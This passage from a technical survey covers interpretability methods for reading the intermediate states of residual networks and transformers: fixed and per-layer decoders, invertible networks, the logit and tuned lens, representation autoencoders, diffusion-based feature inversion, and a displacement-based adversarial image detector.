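A per-layer decoder shows which information about the input remains in a state, while a fixed decoder shows how far the state has moved, as measured by that decoder's output. For example, in the two-number network from the previous section, whose states two perfect decoders $D$ and $D'$ rendered very differently, the state for an input $x$ is $(x, 0)$ after the encoder, $(x, 2)$ after the first block and $(x-1, 3)$ after the second.

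| State | Fixed decoder $D = z_1$ | Fixed decoder $D' = z_1 + 5z_2$ | Decoder retrained for this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x, 0)$ | $x$ | $x$ | $z_1$, returns $x$ |
| $(x, 2)$ | $x$ | $x + 10$ | $z_1$, returns $x$ |
| $(x-1, 3)$ | $x - 1$ | $x + 14$ | $z_1 + 1$, returns $x$ |

The retrained decoder adds back the 1 that the second block subtracted. All the information is intact, but the last column can't show the subtraction.

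Retraining also makes it unimportant which of several equally good decoders training finds. After the second block, for example, $z_1 + z_2/3$ and $z_1 + 1$ both return $x$ for every state that occurs there. A per-layer decoder receives the kind of states it was trained on, while a fixed decoder may receive other kinds after the first block.

The ambiguity returns when one decodes states that no real image produced. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* uses separate decoders for the first hidden layer and the last layer of a 50-layer residual network to view points on a path between the states of two photographs. Training covers the ends of this path but not necessarily the middle. The two decoders also have different architectures, so differences between their pictures may not come from the layers.

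For squared error, there is an exact relation between the two methods. Let $D_k(x_k)$ be the average of all inputs that lead to the state $x_k$, which is the best reconstruction any decoder could give. Then for any fixed decoder $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert D(x_k) - x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert D_k(x_k) - x \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert D(x_k) - D_k(x_k) \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the error that no decoder can avoid, because the state lacks the information. The second is the error that retraining would remove. There is no cross term because the errors of $D_k$ average to zero for each state. In the toy network, the first term is always 0. After the second block, the second term is 1 for $D$ and $14^2 = 196$ for $D'$.

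This suggests a direct test of the claim that a LAP-ResNet preserves information better than an ordinary network. One could make nine copies of the pretrained decoder for each of the two MNIST networks and train each copy on the output of one block. The retrained copy's loss estimates the first term, and subtracting it from the original decoder's loss estimates the second. The claim would be supported if the first term grew faster in the ordinary network than in the LAP-ResNet. If instead the ordinary network's larger changes in the decoded pictures came almost entirely from the second term, its states would have moved without losing much information. The estimate of the first term is likely to be too high for both networks, since a trained copy is rarely the best possible decoder.

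Much of the movement is plausibly harmless. *Readout Representation* (2025) perturbs the activations of VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, by increasing amounts and then recovers an image from each by optimisation. In the early and middle layers, the recovered images remain faithful even after substantial perturbations. But a trained block may well move its states in directions that do more damage than these externally added perturbations.

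### Networks that lose nothing until the end

The limiting case is a network whose input can be computed exactly from every layer. An ordinary residual block isn't easy to invert, because recovering $x_k$ from $x_{k+1}$ requires subtracting $v_k(x_k)$, which depends on the unknown $x_k$.

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, solve this by splitting the state into two halves, $a$ and $b$. Leaving out a step that rearranges the grids without losing any values, a block computes

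$$a' = b, \qquad b' = a + F(b)$$

and the way back is

$$b = a', \qquad a = b' - F(a')$$

The displacement $F(b)$ depends only on the half that the block passes on unchanged, so we can always recompute and subtract it. With $F(b) = b^2$, the state $(1, 2)$ becomes $(2, 5)$. From the new state, we recover $b = 2$ and then $a = 5 - 2^2 = 1$. This works even though squaring can't be undone, since 2 and −2 have the same square.

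One such network, an i-RevNet with 181 million weights, has an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as an ordinary 50-layer ResNet with 26 million weights. An i-RevNet with 29 million weights has an error rate of 26.7%. These networks can lose information only at the end, when they average over positions in the image and compute the class scores. A network can therefore classify photographs accurately without discarding information in its earlier layers, so a low reconstruction loss at some layer doesn't mean that the layers before it have contributed little to the classification.

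A trained decoder might produce blurry pictures from an i-RevNet even though the network has an exact inverse. Jacobsen and colleagues found that this inverse is very sensitive to small changes of the state in many directions, which makes it hard to learn from examples. A poor reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a layer has lost information, because the information may be present in a form that a decoder of ordinary size fails to extract.

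If the decoder for each layer of an i-RevNet were the exact inverse, every picture in the strip would show the same photograph. With a fixed decoder, the pictures would differ greatly, because even a block with $F = 0$ swaps the two halves, which would garble the picture just as reordered grids do.

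## One decoder applied to many layers in other networks

A fixed decoder is useful only if successive layers encode information in roughly the same way. Keeping the state the same shape doesn't guarantee this, since i-RevNet's blocks preserve the shape but swap the state's two halves. Karkar and colleagues did not measure how similar the encoding stays across the layers of their digit networks. The best available evidence comes from image and text transformers, whose layers also add displacements to a state of constant shape. Researchers have given intermediate states of these networks to decoders trained on a different layer.

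### Vision transformers

*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most similar to the digit strips, mainly on two networks. The first, a vision transformer (ViT), classifies photographs. It cuts each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers with a linear map, and passes these lists through a stack of layers called the encoder. The second, the Detection Transformer (DETR), finds and labels the objects in a photograph. It consists of a 50-layer ResNet, then a transformer encoder, then a second transformer that collects information about individual objects.

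Rathjens and colleagues train a separate inverse module for each part of a network. Let $h_0$ be the state that enters the encoder and $h_L$ the encoder's output after $L$ layers. A module $B$ learns to recover the image from $h_0$, and a module $G$ learns to recover $h_0$ from $h_L$, both by minimising squared error. Applying $G$ and then $B$ reconstructs the image from $h_L$ as $B(G(h_L))$. For DETR, the modules have 96 million parameters, compared with 358 million for a complete decoder at every stage, and they train in less than half the time per epoch.

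Every encoder layer outputs a state of the same shape, so both $B(h_k)$ and $B(G(h_k))$ can be computed for the intermediate layers, although neither $B$ nor $G$ was trained on those states. $B$ is the closer counterpart of the autoencoder's decoder, because both were trained on the state just before the first residual layer.

The pictures were best at the layer a module was trained for and gradually worsened with distance from it. In DETR's encoder, both routes mostly shifted the colours. In the ViT, the route through $G$ kept shapes and colours, while $B$ alone produced a strong tile pattern in which the objects and their colours could still be made out. The decline was clearest in DETR's second transformer, whose starting state contains no information about the image. Rathjens and colleagues, who had thought the modules might output only noise for unfamiliar layers, conclude that the states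 change gradually and that one inverse module can serve many layers.

That conclusion rests on example pictures, without an error for each layer. The only errors they give are for states on which the decoders were trained:

| State | Squared error, chained modules | Squared error, one decoder trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, entering the encoder | 0.0186 | (same decoder) |
| DETR, encoder output | 0.0460 | 0.0428 |
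| ViT, entering the encoder | 0.0002 | (same decoder) |
| ViT, encoder output | 0.0094 | 0.0075 |

In the ViT, the error of a matching decoder is almost 40 times as high at the encoder's output as at its input, so some of the decline with depth would remain even if each layer had its own decoder. Measuring the error of $B$ on $h_L$ would show how much of the decline comes from the mismatch between decoder and layer. If that error were close to 0.0075, the first and last states would share practically the same code, but the tiles suggest that it is much higher.

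The tiles and the colour shifts probably have different causes. The tiles can't come from the ViT's states, since the same states keep their shapes when they go through $G$ first. Rathjens and colleagues attribute them to $B$, which works on small neighbourhoods of the image. The colour shifts, however, also appear in DETR with matching modules. When the researchers recoloured a stop sign green, the sign was still green in the picture from the state entering the encoder, but the colour faded in the encoder and the sign was red again in the picture from the second transformer. They therefore predicted that DETR would be less sensitive to colour than the ViT. When they recoloured whole photographs, the ViT's accuracy fell while DETR's performance stayed the same. The two networks were doing different tasks on different datasets, but this is still a rare case where decoded pictures led to a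 prediction about behaviour that held up.

In another experiment, they replaced a random 20% of the lists in a DETR state with identical noise and decoded the result. The pictures became a little blurrier, but nobody could tell which parts of the state were missing, because $B$ had filled the gaps with plausible content. The damage became visible only with a version of $B$ that reconstructs each patch from its own list. This is a reason for caution, because a decoder that combines information from across the image can produce a coherent picture from a state with a fifth of its content destroyed.

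They also trained DETR's $B$ with two other loss functions designed to match structure or perceived similarity. Sharpness and texture varied, but the colour shifts and the drift towards typical shapes remained. This version of the check with several decoders makes it less likely that those changes come from one particular loss. It covered only states with matching inverse modules, so it doesn't show what happens between them.

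### Adding up the contributions of blocks

If a decoder is linear, the contributions of the blocks can be decoded separately and the pictures added. Fu, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders*, use this idea to look inside a masked autoencoder, a network that receives a quarter of an image's patches and has to reconstruct the others. In their version, the state for a hidden patch starts as $f_0$, a learned placeholder combined with the patch's position. Each of $K$ residual blocks then adds information from the visible patches:

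$$f_i = f_{i-1} + g_i(f_{i-1})$$

A final head $h$ turns $f_K$ into pixels. If $h$ is linear, the reconstruction $y$ is a sum of pictures, one for the starting state and one for each block:

$$y = h(f_K) = h(f_0) + h(g_1(f_0)) + \dots + h(g_K(f_{K-1}))$$

However, $h$ is layer normalisation followed by a linear layer, and layer normalisation isn't linear. It subtracts the mean of a state's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Fu and colleagues call the head linear and give no correction.

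A small example without the learned scale and shift shows the problem. The starting state is $f_0 = (3, 1)$ and a single block adds $(0, 4)$. The final state is $(3, 5)$, with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, so it normalises to $(-1, 1)$. Normalising the starting state and the block's contribution separately gives $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which add up to $(0, 0)$ instead of the network's output. The two contributions also appear equally strong, because normalisation gives every vector the same overall size.

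The repair is to divide every term by the standard deviation of the final state, which is 1 here. The contributions are then $(1, -1)$ and $(-2, 2)$, and they add up correctly to $(-1, 1)$. With the learned constants included, the exact sum is

$$y = c + \frac{1}{\sigma(f_K)}\Big[A f_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} A\, g_i(f_{i-1})\Big]$$

where $\sigma(f_K)$ is the standard deviation of the final state, the matrix $A$ combines the subtraction of the mean, the learned scale and the linear layer, and $c$ collects the constant terms. The constant belongs in the sum once. Applying the full head to every term would include it $K + 1$ times, or thirteen times in a decoder with twelve blocks.

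Fu and colleagues report that most of the detail appears in the pictures from later blocks. This finding probably holds despite the normalisation problem. For each patch, the wrong standard deviation changes the contrast of a block's picture, and the repeated constant adds the same pattern to every picture, but neither changes the rest of what the block contributes. The uncorrected pictures can't show how strongly one block contributes compared with another. The finding about detail also has some independent support, because when the decoder's blocks could draw on any layer of the encoder, the later ones learned to rely on earlier encoder layers, where more fine detail should be available.

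An autoencoder with a linear decoder would allow this kind of exact split for the digit strip. The MNIST encoder expands 784 numbers to 6,272, so a linear decoder might still reconstruct digits well.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers apply one decoder to many layers far more often in language models than in image networks. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its layers update a state at each position in the text. At the end, an output layer normalises the last state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this output layer to earlier states as well, a method known as the logit lens:

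$$\text{scores}_k = W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(x_k)$$

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) states that a state taken from the middle of the network must go through the normalisation before decoding. Decoding then gives a ranking of possible next tokens at each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the leading token, and that information the model uses may never appear near the top of the ranking.

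The rankings are usually poor in early layers, for which there are two possible explanations. The model may not have worked out the next token yet, or the state may contain useful information in a form that $W_U$ can't use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of position information stored in directions to which $W_U$ doesn't respond. To deal with the second possibility, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It keeps $W_U$ and adds a small learned correction for each layer, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

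$$\text{scores}_k = W_U(A_k x_k + b_k)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$ until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to those of the model's final output.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a twelve-layer language model on 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often the top-ranked token was correct, with layers numbered from 0.

| State | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
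|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| After layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| After layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| After layer 11, the last | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The correction improves accuracy most in the middle layers, by about 8 points, and has no effect at the end, where the logit lens is the model's own output. After layer 6, the logit lens is 28 points below the final accuracy, and the correction recovers less than a third of that gap. The rest is probably there because the model has not finished computing its prediction by that layer, though a mismatch that no linear correction can fix could also explain it.

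The correction matters more in other measurements. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) decodes what individual units add to the state, and finds an accuracy of 5% to 8% in the middle layers with the raw output matrix and 30% to 36% with a learned correction. In one example, the model completes a pattern by going from "best" to "worst". The relevant steps become visible six layers earlier with the correction than without it, when they appear only in the last three layers.

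A learned correction can also show an answer that the model has yet to reach. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may learn to do some of the later layers' computation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues in which the tuned lens skipped intermediate steps more than the logit lens did.

A correction trained to reproduce the original input would also prevent the strip of decoded images from showing how the blocks change the representation, just as a per-layer decoder does.

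### Chest X-rays and a lens that fails in the middle

Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, checked the logit lens against a model's answers. They tested MedGemma-27B, a medical model that accepts images and text, by giving it a chest X-ray and a yes-or-no question, with or without the written radiology report. They repeated each of the 44,786 trials with an X-ray from another study. To compare the scores for "yes" and "no" throughout the model, they applied its output layer to each of its 62 layers.

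At layer 25, the projected answer agreed with the final answer in 55% of trials with the report and 67% without it. At layer 46, they agreed in 95% of trials with the report and 93% without it. Before layer 46, the lens predicted the final answer no better than always guessing the same answer.

With the report present, swapping the X-ray changed the projected answer at layer 25 in 20% of trials, but it changed the final answer in only 4.7%. The lens doesn't track the model's answer at that depth, so Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues don't conclude from this difference that later layers suppressed a strong influence from the image.

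The middle layers still did some of the processing, though. In another test on 400 cases, the researchers blocked access to the report from a chosen layer onwards. When they blocked it from layer 0, swapping the image changed 7.75% of answers instead of the usual 1.5%. Blocking it from layer 32 or later made no difference. The model therefore no longer needed direct access to the report by layer 32, fourteen layers before the lens became informative.

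The paper also reports that the tuned lens was less accurate than the logit lens, but the evidence is weak. The tuned lens scored 66% against the logit lens's 71% on one set of 186 questions, and 67% against 73% on another set of 52, a difference of three questions. Both comparisons used the final layer, where the logit lens reproduces the model's answer exactly, so a correction can only preserve or break that match. The results suggest that these particular corrections were badly fitted, but they don't show which lens is better at layer 30.

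### Testing a readout by intervention

Agreement with the final answer doesn't show that the model uses what a lens displays. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) tests this by changing the states of models that answer questions about images. Its lens replaces the learned correction with a matrix $J_k$ that measures how small changes in the state at layer $k$ affect the final state, averaged over many examples. The readout is $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_k x_k)$. The matrix comes from the network's later layers, so the lens isn't trained to match the final answer.

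Huang and Wang then altered the part of a state that the lens associates with a concept. This could redirect the model's answers, including answers to questions that take several steps of reasoning. Some effect is expected, since $J_k$ is designed to pick out directions that influence the output. The multi-step questions are stronger evidence, because the altered concept can affect their answers only through further processing.

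In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) applied the output layer to the states of image patches and checked, for example, whether "red" ranked above other colours in the region of a traffic light. Using a small classifier that combined the rankings from all layers, they found evidence for the correct answer in 84% of one model's errors and 70% of another's. They then intervened by increasing the model's attention to the object in question, which corrected errors with such evidence at twice the rate of errors without it. This fits the idea that the information was present and usable, although the objects in the errors with evidence may also have been easier to recognise.

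A similar test on the digit classifier could change a state just enough that its decoded 4 becomes a 9, and check whether the network's answer changes too. A positive result would mean more here than it does for Huang and Wang's lens, because the decoder learned only to reconstruct images and its directions have no built-in connection to the classifier's output.

### Where the match is best

The logit lens uses a decoder trained on the last state, so it is exact there and gets worse at earlier layers. The autoencoder's decoder learned from $x_0$, the state before the first block, so it should match best at the start of the strip and get worse with depth. Rathjens and colleagues' two modules show both patterns in a single encoder, since $B$ does best at the start and $G$ at the end.

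The last pictures in a digit strip show the states closest to the classifier's decision, but the decoder is least suited to those states. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the logit lens as highly informative in the final third of a network. The corresponding part for the autoencoder's decoder is the first few blocks. Wang and colleagues got low accuracies when they fed intermediate states of a vision transformer to its final classifier, but that classifier, like the logit lens's decoder, was trained on states from the end of the network. Their results therefore don't predict how a decoder trained on states from the start would do.

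If the mismatch grows with distance from $x_0$ rather than with the number of blocks, the decoder should suit the LAP-ResNet's later states better than the ordinary network's. The LAP-ResNet's pictures would then be more reliable as well as steadier, and the decoder would cause part of the visible difference between the two strips.

Huang and Wang's lens is harder to adapt. It carries a state forward to the layer where the output matrix can be applied, along a path that the network computes anyway. Bringing $x_5$ to where the autoencoder's decoder can be applied would require going backwards through five blocks, which may not be invertible.

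Huang and Wang also found that the same uninformative tokens tended to rank near the top for different images. They assumed that the states of different images share a large common part, so they subtracted the average state over a set of reference photographs. A digit strip can easily be corrected in a similar way, by subtracting the average movement $x_k - x_0$ over many digits from each state before decoding. In the two-number network from earlier sections, the average movement is $(0, 2)$ after the first block and $(-1, 3)$ after the second, and subtracting it returns every state to $(x, 0)$. The corrected strip hides whatever the blocks do to all digits alike, but it keeps what they do differently to a 4 and a 9, which matters for telling them apart.

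It would also help to train a second decoder on the output of the last block and decode all the states with both. For the input 3, the two-number network's strip is 3, 3, 2 with the decoder $z_1$, which suits the first state, and 4, 4, 3 with $z_1 + 1$, which suits the last. Both strips drop by 1 at the second block. The two decoders won't always agree like this, because $z_1 + z_2/3$ also suits the last state but gives 3, 3.67, 3.

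## Uses, and the step from digits to natural images

The 2020 paper used its digit strips only to compare two training methods on the same frozen encoder. The ordinary network and the LAP-ResNet were about equally accurate, but their pictures differed visibly. That difference could matter to someone who wants to reuse the classifier's last states, for instance to search for sevens with a similar slant. A network whose last pictures still show each digit's slant is a safe choice for this. However, two runs of the same method may also produce different strips, so attributing the difference to the training method would require training several networks with each method.

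The strips could also help to explain individual errors, although the 2020 paper didn't try this. An accuracy of 99.4% leaves about 60 misclassified test digits, few enough to inspect every strip. For a nine that the network classifies as a seven, one would look for the first picture that resembles a seven. If $D(x_0)$ already does, the blocks didn't introduce the resemblance. If no picture does, the head may have made the error, or the blocks may have moved the state in directions that the decoder ignores. A person who knows the wrong answer will easily see a seven too early, so it would be better to have a separate digit classifier label the pictures. Correctly classified nines need the same check, since their pictures may drift towards a seven too. In a similar example from ClaDec, which uses per-layer decoders, a misclassified sandal looked like a sneaker by an intermediate layer.

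The method could also help choose which blocks to examine further, for example with probes or by removing them. The blocks can already be ranked by the length of their displacements, and decoding adds a second ranking, by how much each block changes the picture. In the two-number network from earlier sections, the first block's displacement, $(0, 2)$, is longer than the second's, $(-1, 1)$, but with the decoder $D = z_1$ only the second changes the picture, so the two rankings differ. A block like the first is a good candidate for a probe, because its displacement is large but doesn't show in the pictures.

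For many purposes, measuring the displacements is enough. It requires no decoder or special encoder, so it works on existing residual networks, and it produces numbers that can be averaged over thousands of inputs. Decoding the pictures is worth the extra work only when one needs to know what changed, for example whether the loop of a nine opened or its stem moved.

### Detecting adversarial images without pictures

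In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) detect adversarial images from the displacements alone. They reason that a successful adversarial image starts close to normal images of its own class and ends up among those of another class, so at some block the network must move it differently from its neighbours.

For each block, the detector uses two numbers: the squared length of the displacement divided by its number of entries, and the cosine of the angle between the displacement and a vector of ones. The cosine equals the average entry divided by the root mean square of the entries, so it is high when a displacement raises most of the state's numbers together. For example, the displacement $(0, 2)$ gives 2 and 0.71, and $(-1, 1)$ gives 1 and 0. A 152-layer ResNet has 50 blocks, so it yields 100 numbers per image.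 A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, is trained on these numbers to tell normal images from altered ones.

Karkar and colleagues trained and tested the detector on equal numbers of normal and altered images, so guessing would be right half the time. The altered images included those that had failed to fool the network. The table gives the detector's accuracy for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

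| Attack | Detector trained on the same attack, ordinary network | Detector trained on the same attack, LAP-ResNet | Detector trained only on FGM, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM, a single gradient step | 97.1% | 98.7% | – |
| BIM, repeated gradient steps | 97.5% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| AutoAttack, several attacks combined | 88.9% | 94.1% | 85.1% |
| CW, a search for a very small change | 98.0% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
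| HopSkipJump, which only queries the network | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.0% |

The hardest case was an unfamiliar attack on a larger task. On CIFAR-100, a detector trained on FGM and tested on AutoAttack was right for only 73.3% of images. The rival Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a network's activations are from those of the training data, did about as well in that case (73.1%) but was up to 19 points worse elsewhere.

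When the new detector was trained and tested on the same attack, penalising transport cost raised its accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 1 point on CIFAR-100. It made no difference on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The Mahalanobis detector gained more, 8.3 points on CIFAR-10. On attacks not seen in training, the penalty helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. Karkar and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the features of the training attack less varied, so the detector generalises worse.

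They also give a theoretical reason why the penalty should help. Under their assumptions, a penalised network moves nearby normal inputs in similar ways, and this guarantee weakens as an input gets further from the data. Like the 2020 argument about optimal transport maps, the proof assumes that the data fill some volume, which images probably don't.

These results are from 2023, on small images and attacks known at the time. Karkar and colleagues tested two attacks aimed at the detector. The first used only the detector's verdict on each image, and 6.8% of previously caught images got through. The second also used knowledge of the detector's features, and 14% got through. A more determined attacker might do better. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. Karkar and colleagues report false positive rates below 5% for familiar attacks, but if one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a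 5% rate means about 50 false alarms for every real attack.

A strip could be useful after an alarm, to show what the network has done to the flagged image. But the decoder's pictures are least reliable for unusual states like the ones it would be decoding here.

### A frozen encoder for photographs

Building strips for photographs requires a frozen encoder that keeps the information the classifier needs, and a decoder that matches it. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct is a poor starting point, because its latent space is not organised by what the images contain. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead freeze an encoder that others have already trained to recognise images or fill in missing parts, then train a decoder for it. They call the combination a representation autoencoder.

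The decoder is a vision transformer, and the loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathrm{L1}(\hat{x}, x) + \omega_L\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{x}, x) + \omega_G\lambda\,\mathrm{GAN}(\hat{x}, x), \qquad \hat{x} = D(\varphi(x))$$

L1 is the average absolute difference between pixels. LPIPS compares the two images using features from another pretrained network, which brings it closer to human judgements of similarity than L1. The GAN term uses a further network, trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and favours reconstructions that this network classifies as real. $\omega_L$, $\omega_G$ and $\lambda$ are weights.

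The table compares three such encoders with SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder trained for reconstruction. The middle column gives the reconstruction FID, a distance between the set of reconstructions and the set of originals, where lower is better. The last column gives the accuracy of a single linear layer trained to classify ImageNet photographs from the encoder's output.

| Encoder | Reconstruction FID | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
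|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |
| MAE-B, trained to fill in hidden patches | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2-B, trained on images with text | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| DINOv2-B, trained on images alone | 0.49 | 84.5% |

A good encoder leaves little for the residual blocks after it to do, so the pictures in the strips may hardly change. A linear layer on top of DINOv2-B, for example, already classifies 84.5% of photographs correctly. MAE-B would leave more work for the blocks and has the best reconstruction score. Another option is a task the encoder doesn't already solve, such as recognising diseases in medical scans, but then the decoder would need training on scans as well.

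The materials for such an experiment are available. *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement* (2026) uses a public DINOv2 representation autoencoder that turns a 256 by 256 pixel image into 768 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. That is 196,608 numbers, as many as the image has colour values. Any added blocks would have to keep the 768 by 16 by 16 shape.

They might also have to keep the states at the right length. According to *Learning on the Manifold* (2026), the feature vectors of SigLIP and MAE lie on a hypersphere, so they all have the same length. A residual block can easily change that length. For example, adding a displacement of length 5 at right angles to a vector of length 5 gives a vector of length 7.1. Rescaling each vector before decoding would return it to the sphere, but the decoded image could then not show any change in length.

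### How faithful the reconstructions are

FID scores are a poor measure of how accurately individual pictures are reconstructed, because they compare two whole sets of images. If a decoder swapped its reconstructions of two dog photographs, the score would not change. The standard method does worse on a pixel-by-pixel measure. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 0.60 for it but a peak signal-to-noise ratio of only 18.93 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 11% of the full brightness range. Adding up the outputs of 23 of the encoder's layers, instead of using only the last, improved the FID to 0.18 and the ratio to 27.03 decibels, an error of about 4.5%. The earlier layers evidently hold detail that the last one lacks.

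These figures are for states that come straight from the encoder, but most states in a strip do not. Zheng and colleagues face a similar problem because they decode the output of an image generator, which never exactly matches the encoder's output. They therefore add random noise to the states while training the decoder. This improved the FID of generated images from 4.81 to 4.28 but worsened the FID of reconstructions from 0.49 to 0.57, because the decoder no longer reproduced the finest details.

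Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, come closer to decoding a strip. They give a decoder states from different layers of the encoder, though they don't add classifier blocks. One decoder trained on the average of 23 layers of DINOv3-L, a larger encoder, and another on averages of random subsets of those layers, always with the original photograph as the target.

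| Input to the decoder | Decoder trained on the average of all 23 layers | Decoder trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 23 layers | 27.0 dB | 27.5 dB |
| Average of seven layers | 12.5 dB | 23.8 dB |
| Layer 11 alone | 14.3 dB | 25.1 dB |

The first decoder fails on layer 11, with a typical pixel error of about 19%. The second decoder reconstructs photographs from the same layer with an error of less than 6%, so roughly nine-tenths of the first decoder's squared error comes from the mismatch between decoder and layer. States after a few added blocks might stay closer to the encoder's output than layer 11 does to the average, but this result is a reason not to use a representation autoencoder's decoder on them without checks such as the re-encoding gap.

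Training the first decoder with random noise on its input didn't help, and Du and colleagues explain why. For each patch, the 23 layers differ from their average along at most 22 of 1,024 directions. Noise spreads evenly over all directions, so only about 2% of its squared length falls along those 22. A decoder trained with noise can therefore be tolerant in general but still very sensitive to the changes that layers make. It could also be very sensitive to the changes that training on labels produces.

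Training on random subsets solves the problem but has two drawbacks. The second decoder learned to return the same photograph whichever layers it received, so it tends to hide differences between layers, just as per-layer decoders do. Its reconstructions on the average of all 23 layers also looked less like real photographs as a set than the first decoder's, with a reconstruction FID of 0.42 against 0.18, although their pixels were more accurate.

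### Diffusion models and other generators as decoders

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) turn such a model into a decoder for image classifiers. They freeze a pretrained text-to-image model and add a trainable copy of some of its parts. The copy receives the classifier's last grid of features and adds its output to the frozen model's. The connections from the copy to the frozen model start at zero, so the combined model initially behaves like the original. They then train it to predict the noise in ImageNet photographs, given their features.

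The aim is to generate a natural image with the same features as the original, rather than an exact copy. Neukirch and colleagues test this by running the classifier on the generated image. They measure the cosine similarity between the two images' features and how often the classifier's top class stays the same. They also train versions that receive only the average of the features over all positions in the image.

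| Classifier | Features given to the decoder | Cosine similarity | Same top class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Full grid | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Full grid | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Full grid | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet50 | Average only | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Average only | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Average only | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

When the generator receives only the averaged features, its images are still of acceptable quality, but the classifier assigns about four in five of them to a different top class from the original. For comparison, the same generator scores about 29 when it receives a class name instead of features, a score the authors describe as good. Much of the realism comes from the text "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", which the generator also receives. The versions with averaged features had to be steered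 strongly towards this text to produce natural-looking images.

These experiments decode only the last grid of each classifier, and every layer needs its own decoder, which takes 45 to 60 hours to train on two graphics cards. ResNet50 would allow an easy test of a fixed decoder, because its last three blocks all produce grids of the same shape. The decoder for the last block could process the outputs of the other two without further training. Neukirch and colleagues also decoded states that no photograph had produced, which they made by mixing the features of two images. The results often combined the objects of one image with the background of the other in a sensible way. But the similarity between the mixed features and those of the resulting picture was typically lowest for equal mixtures, so a sharp, coherent picture was not evidence that the decoder had reproduced the state accurately.

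*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator to show concepts, such as "yellow-coloured head", instead of whole states. Its system, VisCoIN, computes a small set of concept activations $\Phi(x)$ from the hidden layers of a pretrained classifier $f$. A learned translator $\Omega$ turns these into an input for a pretrained generator $G$, which produces the picture $\tilde{x} = G(\Omega(\Phi(x)))$. To see what a concept means, one raises or lowers its activation and watches how the picture changes.

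The part of the loss that concerns the picture is

$$\lVert\tilde{x} - x\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\tilde{x} - x\rVert_1 + \beta\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\tilde{x}, x) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f(\tilde{x}), f(x))$$

where the last term is small when the classifier gives similar answers for the picture and the original. Unlike the classification term in ClaDec, it uses the classifier's own answer rather than the true class, so it doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. It does reward the system for drawing features that the classifier recognises. Training also adjusts the concepts themselves to make them easier to picture, whereas the digit decoder has no influence on the blocks. And because the concepts usually contain far fewer numbers than the generator's input, the translator and the generator have to supply the remaining details.

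If a state does not determine whether a bird's head is yellow or blue, a decoder trained on squared error blends the two colours. A diffusion decoder produces a sharp image with one of them, so the uncertainty is visible only across runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise. Decoding the same state with twenty seeds would show which details the state does not determine. Details that stay the same may come from the state, but the generator may also add them by default, as with green grass. The decoder of a representation autoencoder uses no random seed, so the corresponding check is to train several decoders.

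All the states in a strip should share a seed, since otherwise the pictures would differ even if the blocks did nothing. Neukirch and colleagues use the same seed for the pictures before and after they weaken a concept in the features. They repeat the comparison with five seeds and take the median difference.

A single shared seed would not be enough to show a block's effect. Suppose the decoder draws a yellow head for 70% of seeds before a block and 60% after it, and every seed that gives yellow after the block also gives it before. For one seed in ten, the head turns from yellow to blue, as if the block had changed the bird's colour completely, while for the rest it looks the same. The block has only shifted the odds slightly, which is visible only across many seeds.
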